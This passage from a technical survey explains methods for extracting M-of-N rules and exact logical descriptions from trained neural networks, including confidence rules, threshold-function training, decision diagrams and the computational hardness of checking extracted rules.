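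Tran and Garcez replace the weights into hidden unit $j$ with $c_j s_{ij}$, where each $s_{ij}$ is −1, 0 or 1 and $c_j$ is a positive number called the unit's confidence score. They choose both by minimising squared error. This is the same fitting problem as the template match above, with $c_j$ as the scale factor, but they search for the solution differently. The program starts by keeping every link and setting $c_j$ to the average of $|w|$. Dropping a link adds $w^2$ to the error and keeping it adds $(|w| - c_j)^2$, so the program drops every link for which $|w|$ is at most half of $c_j$. It then recomputes $c_j$ as the average over the remaining links and repeats until nothing changes.

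With weights of 2, −1 and −0.5, the average size is 1.17. The last weight is less than half of that, so it goes, the average rises to 1.5, and the search stops. This gives the confidence rule

1.5 : $h$ ← $x_1$ and not $x_2$.

The search is fast but doesn't always find the best fit. With weights of 10, 3 and 3, the average is 5.33 and the search keeps all three links, for a squared error of 32.7. Keeping only the first would give an error of 18. Comparing every N, as in the template search, avoids this problem and takes little extra computation.

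For a machine with 784 visible and 500 hidden units, the new representation cuts storage from about 25 million bits to 816,000. Tran and Garcez compared the original and compressed features as inputs to a support vector machine, a separate classifier. When the machine producing the features had 500 hidden units, the classifier's accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, was 98.55% with the original features and 98.53% with the compressed ones. The corresponding figures were 94.85% and 94.71% on handwritten letters, and 95.0% and 94.3% on a set of faces with only 30 test images.

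These figures support the method as compression, but they are much weaker evidence about the rules because they measure the accuracy of the classifier that uses the hidden units, not the fidelity of each hidden unit's rule. On the faces and the full set of digits, the features also improved only slightly on a classifier that used the raw images, so accuracy on those tasks could hardly show whether compression had damaged the features.

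The compressed unit also differs from the rule written for it, which drops the unit's bias and requires every literal to be true. The unit adds $c_j$ for each positive literal that is true, subtracts $c_j$ for each negated literal that is false, and adds its original bias. It therefore counts true literals, and the bias helps determine how many are enough.

This did little harm in a small test. Tran and Garcez trained a machine with ten hidden units on the truth table of exclusive-or and printed the rules for eight of them. Three of the eight have the rule "$x$ and $y$", and the others cover the remaining three combinations of $x$ and $y$. Linked to the answer $z$, they give the four correct rules for exclusive-or if one ignores the confidence scores.

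### Adding M to confidence rules

Odense shows that the "and" reading can be very inaccurate. Suppose ten visible units all have the same positive weight into a hidden unit with no bias. Under the confidence rule, the hidden unit is on only when all ten are on. But if the weight is large, any one of them will almost certainly turn it on. If all 1,024 inputs are equally likely, the rule is right on only about 0.15% of them. Increasing the weight raises the rule's confidence but slightly lowers its fidelity. Odense proves that a rule can have arbitrarily high confidence and arbitrarily low fidelity, so the confidence score can't measure how far to trust a rule.

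The remedy is to keep the literals and choose M. Odense calculates the lowest possible input to the hidden unit, which is its bias plus all its negative weights. M is the smallest number for which adding M times the confidence raises this total to at least 0, where the unit is as likely to be on as off. If using all the literals still leaves the total below 0, the program adds the link with the next largest weight and tries again. If no links are left, it writes a rule that never holds.

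For the unit with weights 2, −1 and −0.5 and no bias, the lowest input is −1.5 and the confidence is 1.5, so M is 1 and the rule becomes 1-of-{$x_1$, not $x_2$}. This fixes the cases where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both on, which the "and" rule missed, but creates a new error when only $x_3$ is on. "Not $x_2$" then satisfies the rule although the unit's input is −0.5. The error arises because the confidence of 1.5 is the average of 2 and 1, and the true literal is the weaker one. Odense acknowledges this weakness and notes that a program could use the smallest weights instead of the average without taking much longer. Using the smallest weights would be the first condition of the exactness test.

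Odense compared the two kinds of confidence rule with a hill-climbing search on 12 small machines. Each machine learned the truth table of a logical function, with one visible unit for the function's answer and the rest for its inputs. Hill climbing resembles TREPAN's search for M-of-N tests, but it adds links in order of strength and tries to lower the expected error. The table gives the probability that a rule disagrees with its hidden unit, averaged over all hidden units and all settings of the visible units:

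| Function | Visible units | Hidden units | Hill climbing | "And" rules | M-of-N confidence rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3 | 10 | 9.9% | 22.8% | 11.5% |
| XOR | 6 | 20 | 11.0% | 33.4% | 10.7% |
| XOR | 9 | 30 | 10.4% | 27.7% | 12.3% |
| NAND | 3 | 10 | 12.8% | 23.0% | 15.6% |
| NAND | 6 | 20 | 12.1% | 25.4% | 13.1% |
| NAND | 9 | 30 | 12.3% | 27.2% | 13.0% |
| OR | 3 | 10 | 14.2% | 23.3% | 16.1% |
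| OR | 6 | 20 | 11.3% | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| OR | 9 | 30 | 13.7% | 36.1% | 14.4% |
| AND | 3 | 10 | 8.8% | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| AND | 6 | 20 | 10.7% | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| AND | 9 | 30 | 10.5% | 28.2% | 12.4% |

Choosing M cut the average error from 26% to 13%, and hill climbing did only slightly better, at 11%. Extracting the M-of-N rules took about 0.04 seconds for the machines with nine visible units, while hill climbing took 74 to 89 seconds because it checks every setting of the visible units. Hill climbing found shorter rules for those machines, averaging three or four literals instead of five or six.

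Part of the 13% error, which looks high for such small networks, is unavoidable because the hidden units are random. If a unit turns on with probability 0.8 for some input, any fixed answer for that input is wrong at least 20% of the time. Odense's figures don't separate this unavoidable error from mistakes in the rules. The results for hill climbing suggest that most of the remaining error comes either from randomness or from units that no M-of-N rule fits well.

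### Training by satisfying constraints

Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, gave up gradient descent altogether. In their networks every input and every unit's output is −1 or 1. A unit outputs the sign of its weighted sum, and two further conditions hold during training. The squares of a unit's $m$ weights must add up to $m$, and the weighted sum must never come closer to zero than a margin

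$$\mu = \sqrt{m/\sigma},$$

where the user chooses $\sigma$.

Together these conditions prevent most inputs from affecting the unit's output. An input $i$ matters if, for some setting of the other inputs, flipping it changes the output. The sums before and after that flip differ by $2|w_i|$ and lie on opposite sides of zero, so at least one of them is within $|w_i|$ of zero. The margin condition therefore requires $|w_i| \geq \mu$. If $n$ inputs matter, their squared weights add up to at least $n\mu^2 = nm/\sigma$. The squares of all the weights add up to only $m$, so $n$ can't be more than $\sigma$. If $n$ equals $\sigma$, the weights of those inputs account for the whole total, so each has size $\mu$ and every other weight is 0.

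Elser and Lal mostly used $\sigma = 3$. A unit can't depend on exactly two inputs, because the one with the larger weight would always decide the result. So each unit either copies one input, possibly negated, or is a 2-of-3 rule. Every unit also has a link to a constant input of −1. If the constant is one of the three inputs, the rule becomes an "and" or an "or" of the other two, depending on the sign of the link.

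A larger $\sigma$ allows longer rules, but not every M-of-N rule. With $\sigma = 5$, a unit with four ordinary literals and the constant can compute 2-of-4 or 3-of-4. It can't compute 1-of-4, because that would need a constant link three times as strong as the others, which requires a $\sigma$ of at least 13. Such a rule has to be built from several units. Elser and Lal intend this, since they want the complexity in the wiring between units, not inside them. With $\sigma = 9$, every unit is a majority rule except one type, in which one input has twice the weight of each of three others.

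The proof assumes that a unit receives every combination of its relevant inputs during training. This can fail when two units in the layer below always agree, because the next unit can then split one weight between them in any proportion without changing its output on the training data. In Elser and Lal's five-layer networks, the first-layer weights were close to the predicted sizes, but the weights in higher layers varied more, which they attribute to this effect.

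Training has to find weights that meet all the conditions at once. The program gives each training example its own copy of the whole network, including the weights, and uses two sets of constraints. The first set requires every unit in every copy to satisfy its threshold and margin, but lets the copies differ. The second requires all copies to have the same weights and each unit's output to equal the inputs it supplies. The smallest change that satisfies either set is easy to calculate. The program combines the two changes repeatedly until the gap between them is zero, which means that one set of weights satisfies every constraint.

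The first test was the multiplication table for two-bit numbers. The program found a circuit of nine AND and OR gates. An exhaustive search showed that the smallest possible circuit has eight. The three-bit table needed four layers of units and about 500,000 iterations.

A harder test used random five-layer logic circuits that turned one 32-bit string into another. The program saw only pairs of input and output strings. With 128 training pairs, its accuracy on new strings stayed well below 100%, but with 256 or more it appeared to be approaching 100% when it reached the limit of a million iterations. Elser and Lal estimate that 132 to 176 pairs contain just enough information to identify the circuits, so the method needed few more examples than the minimum. Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent on the same data showed no sign of reaching 100%, but they were not designed for learning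 logic.

The comparison was closer on rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Elser and Lal's program appeared to need only 96 examples to learn one step of the rule in a world of 16 cells. Gradient descent also reached perfect accuracy with 96 examples once they added a penalty that favours sparse weights, but it had trouble fitting even the training data when predicting two steps at once.

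The trained rule 30 network is a good example of readable hidden units. Tracing the large weights back from one output cell gives a complete circuit. For a cell $y$ with neighbours $x$ and $z$, one such circuit consists of four M-of-N rules:

- $h_1$ if 2 of {$x$, $y$, $z$}
- $h_2$ if 2 of {not $x$, $y$}
- $h_3$ if 1 of {$x$, $z$}
- the cell turns on if 2 of {not $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$}

These rules give the correct answer for all eight combinations of $x$, $y$ and $z$.

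### Explaining a network or replacing it

The rule 30 circuit fully explains the network it came from, but nobody had another network for this task that needed explaining. Elser and Lal's method, like Setiono's, produces a network that people can use in place of an ordinary one, so the fair test is whether the replacement is accurate enough. If it is, Craven's objection is much weaker, because nobody has a reason to prefer the unreadable network.

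On logical tasks the replacement can be better than the ordinary network, but the evidence from natural data is much weaker. Elser and Lal trained a network to summarise 1,024 images of the digit 4 with 16 typical images, which matched 81.0% of the pixels, compared with 82.6% for a standard clustering algorithm. For recognising small greyscale digits, a network with no hidden units generalised better with $\sigma = 1$ than with $\sigma = 100$. Strictly applied, $\sigma = 1$ would let each unit depend on only one pixel. No weights could meet that condition, so the program found the closest compromise, and the proof of sparse, equal weights doesn't apply to the result.

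Tran and Garcez's compressed machine can replace the original machine if it supplies good features, which it did. It can explain the original only if each rounded unit behaves like the unit it came from, which is what Odense measured for the rules.

A readable replacement, like a TREPAN tree, can match an ordinary network's answers without showing how that network works. Elser and Lal trained three networks on the same circuit data from different random starts. The networks learned at almost the same rate, but their weights were completely different. Both output cells traced in the rule 30 experiment follow the same rule, but one trace gave the four rules above and the other gave a circuit with an extra layer and only "and" and "or" gates.

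## Translating a threshold unit exactly, and the cost of checking a rule

A logical formula can exactly describe any threshold unit with binary inputs, whatever its weights, because the unit has finitely many possible inputs and gives a fixed output for each. This requires neither rounding the weights, which changes the unit, nor training the unit to have equal weights, which restricts what it can compute. However, the formula may be very long and may take a lot of work to find.

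### Counting with a decision diagram

An M-of-N rule has a compact exact description, which follows from the step that Beck and colleagues used to shorten formulas. The rule is satisfied if either M of the first N − 1 literals hold, or M − 1 of them hold and the last one does too. Repeating this step lowers the numbers until either M reaches 0 and the rule is satisfied, or M exceeds the number of literals left and the rule fails.

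Written this way, the formula for 5-of-13 has 2,001 literals, compared with 6,435 in DNF. Much of the shorter formula is repetition. For example, the formula for 3-of-5 contains those for 3-of-4 and 2-of-4, which both contain the formula for 2-of-3. Beck and colleagues' program computes 2-of-3 once, stores the result and reuses it, a technique called dynamic programming.

A binary decision diagram avoids the repetition in the description itself. It is a flow chart for working out a true-or-false answer. Each decision node names one input and has two arrows out of it, one for true and one for false. Following the arrows from the top node leads to one of two end nodes, "on" or "off". A decision tree works the same way, but in a diagram several arrows can lead to the same node, so tests shared by different branches appear only once.

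To build the diagram for an M-of-N rule, test the literals one at a time and keep count of how many were true and how many were false. The answer is settled as soon as M have been true or N − M + 1 have been false. Until then, the number of true literals is between 0 and M − 1, and the number of false ones is between 0 and N − M. Each combination of the two counts needs one node, because it makes no difference which literals were true. The diagram therefore has

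$$M(N-M+1)$$

decision nodes. Butler, Herscovici and colleagues (1997), in *Average and Worst Case Number of Nodes in Decision Diagrams*, give the same figure for what they call voting functions, plus two for the end nodes.

For 5-of-13, the diagram has 5 × 9 = 45 decision nodes, while the DNF has 1,287 clauses and a decision tree would have 2,001 internal nodes. The diagram stays manageable for longer rules because it never has more than $(N+1)^2/4$ decision nodes. With 100 literals, the worst case is 2,550 nodes, while the DNF for 50-of-100 has about $10^{29}$ clauses.

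### Units with unequal weights

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to threshold units with any whole-number weights. Because the weights can differ, the program tracks the partial sum instead of the count of true literals. If the first three inputs have weights 3, 2 and 1, switching on only the first gives a partial sum of 3, and so does switching on only the other two. The unit then responds identically to the remaining inputs, so both paths can lead to the same node. The program goes through the inputs in order, makes one node for each partial sum that can occur, and finally merges equivalent nodes.

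This handles units that no single M-of-N rule fits. For example, Craven's unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9 needs five decision nodes. One tests $x_1$ and leads to "off" if $x_1$ is false. The other four check whether at least two of {$x_2$, $x_3$, not $x_5$} hold.

Shi and colleagues give an example of a unit with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 on inputs A, B and C, which fires when the weighted sum is at least 0.52. They describe it in two cases. If C is off, A or B must be on for the unit to fire, and if C is on, both A and B must be on. These two cases are equivalent to a simpler rule, 2-of-{A, B, not C}.

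The time and memory the method needs depend on the number of different partial sums. If $W$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, both are at most proportional to $nW$ for a unit with $n$ inputs. With weights of 1, $W$ is no more than about $2n$, so time and memory grow no faster than $n^2$. But adding one digit to every weight makes $W$ ten times as large while lengthening the list of weights only slightly. The method is therefore fast when the numbers are small but can be very slow when they are large. Computer scientists call such methods pseudo-polynomial.

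Trained weights aren't whole numbers, so the program first multiplies them by a constant and drops the remaining decimals. The diagram is then exact for the rounded unit, which may differ from the original. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of this rounding on single units with 256 inputs, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. Extra digits had hardly any effect on accuracy, at least on this task, but the diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and with five digits all ten runs ran out of memory.

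The order in which a diagram tests the inputs also matters when the weights differ, and $n$ inputs have $n!$ possible orders. Eén and Sörensson (2006), in *Translating Pseudo-Boolean Constraints into SAT*, suggest testing the inputs from largest weight to smallest. They also simplify the weights first. For example, they take the condition $4x + 3y - 3z \geq -1$. Replacing $z$ with its negation gives $4x + 3y + 3(\text{not } z) \geq 2$. Each weight alone is enough to reach 2, so the program can cut all three to 2, and the condition becomes 1-of-{$x$, $y$, not $z$}.

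Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, avoid choosing an order in advance. With inputs of −1 and 1, they define a unit's margin $\rho$ as the smallest distance between its weighted sum and the threshold, divided by the sum of its weights' absolute values. For $n$ inputs, their diagrams have at most on the order of $(n^2/\rho^4)\ln(1/\rho)$ nodes, so a unit with a wide margin gets a small diagram. However, building one requires going through all $2^n$ input combinations, which limits the method to units with few inputs. The bound is also very loose for M-of-N rules. With equal weights, their margin is at most $1/N$, so the bound is at least on the order of $N^6 \ln N$, although the smallest diagram never has more than about $N^2/4$ nodes.

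### When no small diagram exists

Some threshold units have no compact decision diagram, whatever the order of their inputs. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (de Colnet, 2021) constructs units with $n^2$ inputs for which every decision diagram has size exponential in $n$. The same is true of DNNF circuits, a more flexible format that includes decision diagrams and DNF formulas. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption.

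The inputs of de Colnet's units form an $n \times n$ grid. In binary, each weight contains exactly two 1s, one marking the input's row and one marking its column. If exactly one input is on in every row and every column, the weights add up to exactly the threshold. There are $n!$ ways to do this, and each part of a circuit can cover only a small share of them without also accepting a combination of inputs that falls short of the threshold. These units need enormous weights, ranging from 1,025 to 524,800 on a 10 × 10 grid. Nothing suggests that training produces such units, but they show that no method can translate every threshold unit into a diagram that is both exact and short.

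Finding the diagram can also be hard. Shi and colleagues point out that compiling a threshold unit with arbitrary weights is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check a proof of any "yes" answer in polynomial time. Whether all of these problems can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

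### Compiling a whole network

Once every unit has its own circuit, a program can connect the circuits the way the units are connected in the network. The combined circuit gives the network's output for any input, but it isn't yet easy to analyse. Shi and colleagues therefore convert it into a sentential decision diagram, which generalises the ordinary decision diagram and can be exponentially smaller.

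Shi and colleagues did this for small convolutional networks, which apply the same few weights at many positions in an image. The networks classified 16 × 16 black-and-white images of two digits. They were trained with S-shaped activation functions, which Shi and colleagues then replaced with step functions, so the circuits are exact for the altered networks. They compiled a network that told 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy into a diagram with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. They used an older compiler by Chan and Darwiche, which accepts weights without rounding but in the worst case produces about $2^{n/2}$ nodes for a unit with $n$ inputs.

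With such a diagram, a program can answer questions about all $2^{256}$ possible images. Shi and colleagues trained two networks to tell 1s from 2s. The networks had similar accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%, but the minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the answer, averaged over every possible image, was 11.77 for the first and only 3.62 for the second.

Networks whose weights are all −1 or 1 are more convenient because every unit is already a counting condition. *BDD4BNN* (2021) describes a program that builds diagrams for whole blocks of such units. The program repeatedly divides a block's conditions in half, builds a diagram for each condition, and joins the diagrams, keeping only the inputs that the preceding block can produce.

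### Shorter formulas for majority units and decision lists

Diagrams are useful to a computer, but a person would usually prefer a formula. In *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020) look for short formulas in two forms. One is the majority function, their name for an M-of-N rule. The other is the decision list, a chain of steps of the form "if this literal is true, answer on (or off), otherwise continue".

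Their program negates inputs where necessary to make all the weights positive, then sorts the weights from largest to smallest. To find a decision list, it first tests the input with the largest weight, $x_1$. If that weight alone reaches the threshold, the formula is "$x_1$ or (the rest)". If all the other weights together fall short of the threshold, the formula is "$x_1$ and (the rest)", with the threshold for the rest lowered by $x_1$'s weight. The program then repeats the test on the rest, and stops without a decision list if neither condition holds.

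Suppose a unit has weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on inputs $x_1$ to $x_6$ and fires when the sum is at least 1. Without $x_1$ the others reach only 0.8, so $x_1$ is necessary and the rest must supply 0.5. Without $x_2$ they reach only 0.4, so $x_2$ is necessary too, and any one of the last four can supply the remaining 0.1. The formula is "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and ($x_3$ or $x_4$ or $x_5$ or $x_6$)", which has six literals. An earlier algorithm by Hiroshi Tsukimoto writes the same function as four "and" clauses with twelve literals in total.

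The unit with weights 2, 1 and 1 that no M-of-N rule fits, "$x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)", is a decision list, but 2-of-3 is not, because no single literal can determine its output. So the program also tests for an M-of-N rule, using the exactness test but requiring the rule to list every input. If the unit is neither a decision list nor such a rule, the program splits it into two cases, with $x_1$ on and with $x_1$ off, and starts again on each case. The result is always exact, but it can be exponentially long.

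Requiring a rule to list every input can produce a long formula for a simple unit. Liu and colleagues give the example of a unit with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29. The unit is exactly 3-of-6, and the last input never affects the result. But because a 3-of-7 rule would be wrong, the program starts splitting and produces a formula of 34 literals. The full exactness test, which allows dropped inputs, finds the short rule immediately, because the three smallest kept weights add up to 30, which is above the threshold, and the two largest plus the dropped one add up to only 24, which is below it.

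Liu and colleagues also extracted rules from trained networks with up to three hidden layers, but these experiments provide little evidence about M-of-N rules because they left out the M-of-N step for simplicity. The researchers also limited each term to three literals to keep the formulas short, which made the translation inexact. On congressional votes, the extracted rule classified 98.3% of members correctly. A single condition, a vote against freezing physicians' fees, identified Democrats with 96.9% accuracy. On mushrooms, a rule with four literals was 99.7% accurate. Training the mushroom network to a much lower error produced a rule with more than 20 literals.

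### Why an exact formula may still be unreadable

The longer mushroom rule illustrates a general problem with exact translation. Liu and colleagues suspected that the extra training had made the network overfit. MofN can drop the accidental details that an overfitted network has picked up, but an exact translation must keep them all because they are part of what the network computes.

A simple function can be unrecognisable in the wrong notation. Someone reading the 45-node diagram for 5-of-13 would have to notice that the nodes form a regular grid before realising that the unit only counts. The digit network's 28,735 edges are too many to read one by one, so Shi and colleagues used a program to answer specific questions about the network.

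Rewriting a network as an exact DNF formula may take a great deal of work without making questions about it any easier for a program to answer. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues considered nine questions that someone might ask about a classifier, such as which inputs are irrelevant or how many cases belong to a class. A program can answer all nine in polynomial time for decision trees, but none of them for DNF formulas or networks of threshold units unless P equals NP.

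### Checking a rule against a whole network

Most extracted rules aren't exact translations, so a rule may not be true of the network on every input. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Adrian Wurm studies how hard it is to check whether it is. The paper's rules have the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". In an M-of-N rule, the "if" part requires at least, at most or exactly a certain number of the listed conditions to be true.

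This definition is broader than the usual one, because each condition can be any logical combination of linear inequalities, not just a literal. Each rule also works in only one direction, so stating that a unit is equivalent to an M-of-N rule takes two of them: if at least M literals are true, the unit is on, and if at most M − 1 are true, it is off.

Wurm proves that checking MofN rules is co-NP-complete, both for networks of rectified linear (ReLU) units and for Boolean networks, whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. A problem is in co-NP if a computer can check a proof of any "no" answer in polynomial time. For a Boolean network, the proof is an input that breaks the rule. A ReLU network accepts any real numbers, so the proof lists which units are active and which inequalities hold. These give a set of linear conditions, and a computer can quickly check whether any input satisfies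 them all.

"Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. To show this, Wurm uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. The proof for ReLU networks builds the clauses into a network:

1. Each variable gets an input between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, one for the variable and one for its negation. At most one of the two can be above 0.
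2. Each clause gets a unit that adds up its three literals and limits the total to 1.
3. The output adds up the clause units and subtracts one less than the number of clauses, with a minimum of 0. It reaches 1 only if every clause unit does.

The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is true exactly when no assignment satisfies the clauses. A method that could always check such rules quickly could therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

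For Boolean networks, Wurm's proof puts the logical formula into the rule instead. The "if" part is the formula and the "then" part is always false, so the rule holds only if nothing satisfies the formula. This works for any network, so the difficulty comes entirely from the complicated condition. The proof doesn't show that a plain M-of-N rule over literals is hard to check.

A proof by Liu and colleagues closes that gap by turning 3SAT into a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit stands for a clause and fires if at least one of its three literals is true, and the output fires if all the hidden units do. Every unit is exactly an M-of-N rule, 1-of-3 in the hidden layer and N-of-N at the output, and a decompositional method could read these rules from the weights immediately. Yet deciding whether any input makes the output fire is NP-hard, so a person can have a short, exact rule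 for every unit and still be unable to answer this basic question about the network.

### Why a single unit is easier

Testing whether a rule is exact for a single unit takes only two sums, because sorting the weights identifies the worst cases. In a network, the inputs to later units depend on one another, and it is hard to work out which combinations of hidden activations can occur. For example, if one hidden unit is on only when $x_1$ is on and another is on only when $x_1$ is off, an output unit that requires both will never fire, even though each hidden unit can turn on.

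The equal weights of the literals in an M-of-N rule also matter, because deciding whether two threshold units with arbitrary weights compute the same function is co-NP-hard, a result Liu and colleagues cite from earlier work. They use a similar idea to show that two hidden units are enough to make a network hard to analyse. Both units have the same large whole-number weights, but one fires when the sum is at least $b$ and the other when it is at least $b+1$. The output fires when the first is on and the second is off. This happens only if some of the weights add up to exactly $b$, and finding out whether any do is known to be NP-hard. Liu and colleagues' method for computing how often a network turns on works well when there are few hidden units and their weights are small whole numbers.

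These results concern the worst case. They don't show that the problems take exponential time, and they don't rule out checking a particular network, as the digit experiments demonstrate. Thrun had already used validity interval analysis to test rules against a network's weights in the 1990s, although Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. Validity interval analysis largely ignores how the units depend on one another, so it can fail to confirm a true rule.

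Wurm also proves that no finite set of MofN rules can completely determine the numerical output of a ReLU network unless that output is constant. Wherever the output varies, one can alter the network slightly without breaking any rule. This is less of a problem for classification, where the rules need only determine the class.

### What agreement on a sample leaves open

Because a complete check can be hard, most researchers measure fidelity on a sample of inputs. If a rule agrees with the network on all of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs, one can be 95% confident that it disagrees on less than 0.03% of inputs drawn the same way. That is good evidence about typical behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the rule always matches the network.

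As an extreme example, Liu and colleagues designed a network that fires only when all 20 of its inputs are on. The rule "the output is always off" is wrong on one of the 1,048,576 possible input patterns. They ran 100 trials with 100 random patterns each and never saw the output turn on. Those 10,000 draws had less than a 1% chance of including the right pattern. Their exact method found the correct probability from the weights.

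A rule can also have many exceptions that never appear in the test data. In the network that told 0s from 1s, Shi and colleagues found three pixels that, when white, guarantee the answer "0" whatever the other 253 pixels show. They filled in those other pixels to make an image that looks like a 1, and the network classified it as a 0. There are $2^{253}$ images with those three pixels white, and a rule could be wrong about many of them and still have perfect fidelity on a test set of ordinary handwritten digits.

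## M-of-N rules for each layer of a convolutional network

The main objection to extracting rules unit by unit is that a rule can correctly describe when a hidden unit switches on and still mean nothing to a reader. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns, so no single unit stands for anything a person would recognise. The objection applies most strongly to deep networks, which have several hidden layers.

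Thrun raised this objection in the mid-1990s, early in the history of rule extraction, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Like Craven, Thrun didn't want to limit extraction to specially built networks, partly because this would discourage distributed representations, which many people credit for networks' ability to generalise. Frosst and Hinton (2017) went further in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, concluding that it "seems wise to abandon" explanations based on individual hidden units. They argued that a unit's effect depends on what all the other units in its layer are doing, and that deep networks rely on a very large number of weak regularities, some of them accidents of the training set. They instead trained a decision tree to imitate the network. On MNIST, this tree was 96.76% accurate, compared with 99.21%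 for the network and 94.45% for a tree trained without the network's help.

Researchers now usually state the objection in terms of polysemantic neurons, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as neurons that respond strongly to several concepts people would see as unrelated. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classifies superposition as a kind of distributed representation, so the current objection is a more specific version of Thrun's.

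In work presented at a 2019 workshop, Odense and d'Avila Garcez directly tested whether M-of-N extraction can work on deep networks. They asked how closely a rule of a given length can match a hidden unit. This question addresses only part of the objection, because a short, accurate rule may still refer to units that have no meaning.

### Choosing the cut-offs

The hidden units in these networks have graded activations, so each one needs a cut-off. Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose it using information gain. A unit's average activation would be easier to use but is often a poor cut-off, because if the activations are heavily skewed, being above average may reveal little about the unit's effect on the network.

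Information gain depends on entropy, which measures how mixed a set of answers is. If a share $p_c$ of the examples has answer $c$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

bits. An even mixture of two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and a set with only one answer has an entropy of 0. A cut-off divides the examples into two groups, and its information gain is the entropy of the whole set minus the average entropy of the groups, weighted by their size.

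Odense gives an example with two inputs and one hidden unit. The hidden unit computes $x_2 - x_1$, and the network answers 1 if the result is at least 0. There are three examples:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Hidden activation | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |

The three answers have an entropy of 0.92 bits. A cut-off of 0 for the hidden unit separates the 1s from the 0 perfectly, so its information gain is the full 0.92 bits. The literal to explain, H, is therefore "the activation is at least 0".

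The program then chooses the cut-off for each input that gives the highest information gain about H. For $x_2$, a cut-off of 1 again gains 0.92 bits. For $x_1$, the best cut-off is also 1, but it separates only the second example from the others. The other two examples have different values of H, so the average entropy is 0.67 bits and the gain is 0.25 bits. Because $x_1$ has a negative weight, the program negates its literal, which becomes "$x_1$ is below 1".

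A filter in a convolutional layer has a separate unit for each position in the image. For each filter, the program extracts a rule only for the unit whose best cut-off gives the most information about the network's output.

### Searching along the weight ranking

Once the literals are fixed, the program ranks them by the size of their weights. For every N, it takes the first N literals in the ranking and tries every M. A unit with 25 inputs has 325 such rules, plus one that always holds and one that never does. Without the ranking, there would be about 419 million. Each rule can be scored independently, so the scoring can run on many computers at once.

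The exactness test for a single threshold unit also needs only the largest weights. For approximate rules, Odense proves that if the inputs are binary and every combination is equally likely, the most accurate rule with N literals uses the N largest weights.

The proof compares two rules with the same M and the same literals, except that one rule has a "heavy" literal where the other has a "light" one. The rules disagree only when exactly M − 1 of their shared literals are true and exactly one of the two differing literals is true. These inputs form pairs that differ only in which of those two literals is true. Within each pair, the unit's weighted sum is larger for the input where the heavy literal is true. If the unit is on for both inputs or off for both, each rule matches the unit on one input. Otherwise the unit is on only for the input where the heavy literal is true, and the heavy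 rule matches it on both. The heavy rule is therefore at least as accurate as the light rule over all inputs.

The argument fails if one member of a pair is more common than the other, as happens when inputs are correlated. For example, a unit with weights 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 3.5 is exactly 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$} over all eight binary inputs. But if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal in the data, together they add either 4 or 0, so $x_2$ alone determines the output, even though $x_1$ has the largest weight. The best rule with one literal is then "$x_2$", but the program never tries it because $x_1$ ranks first. It can still find the 2-of-3 rule, which is accurate but longer than necessary.

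The guarantee doesn't cover images, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. It can also fail when different inputs have different cut-offs. The ranking is therefore only a heuristic for convolutional networks.

### Trading accuracy against length

The program chooses the rule with the lowest value of

$$L = E + \beta C,$$

where $E$ is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, $C$ is the rule's complexity, and the user sets $\beta$. With $\beta = 0$ only accuracy counts. Repeating the search with larger values shows how much accuracy each simplification costs.

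Complexity starts from the number of literals in the rule's DNF. Because this number grows so fast, Odense and d'Avila Garcez take its logarithm and divide by the largest value possible for a unit with $n$ inputs:

$$C = \frac{\log\left(M\binom{N}{M}\right)}{\log\left(K\binom{n}{K}\right)}, \qquad K = \left\lceil \frac{n+1}{2} \right\rceil.$$

They demonstrate the procedure on a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One first-layer filter covers a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, so each of its units has 25 inputs. The program selected the unit centred near the top edge of the picture and gave it a cut-off of 0.0004, which for a ReLU unit practically means "on at all". As $\beta$ increases, the best rule for this unit changes from 5-of-13 to 3-of-4 and then to a single literal. Odense's thesis goes through a different filter in the same way:

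| Filter | Rule | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper | 5-of-13 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| Workshop paper | 3-of-4 | 0.14 | 4.3% |
| Workshop paper | 1-of-1 | 0 | 13% |
| Thesis | 3-of-6 | 0.23 | 6.1% |
| Thesis | 2-of-4 | 0.14 | 7.7% |
| Thesis | 2-of-3 | 0.10 | 10.0% |
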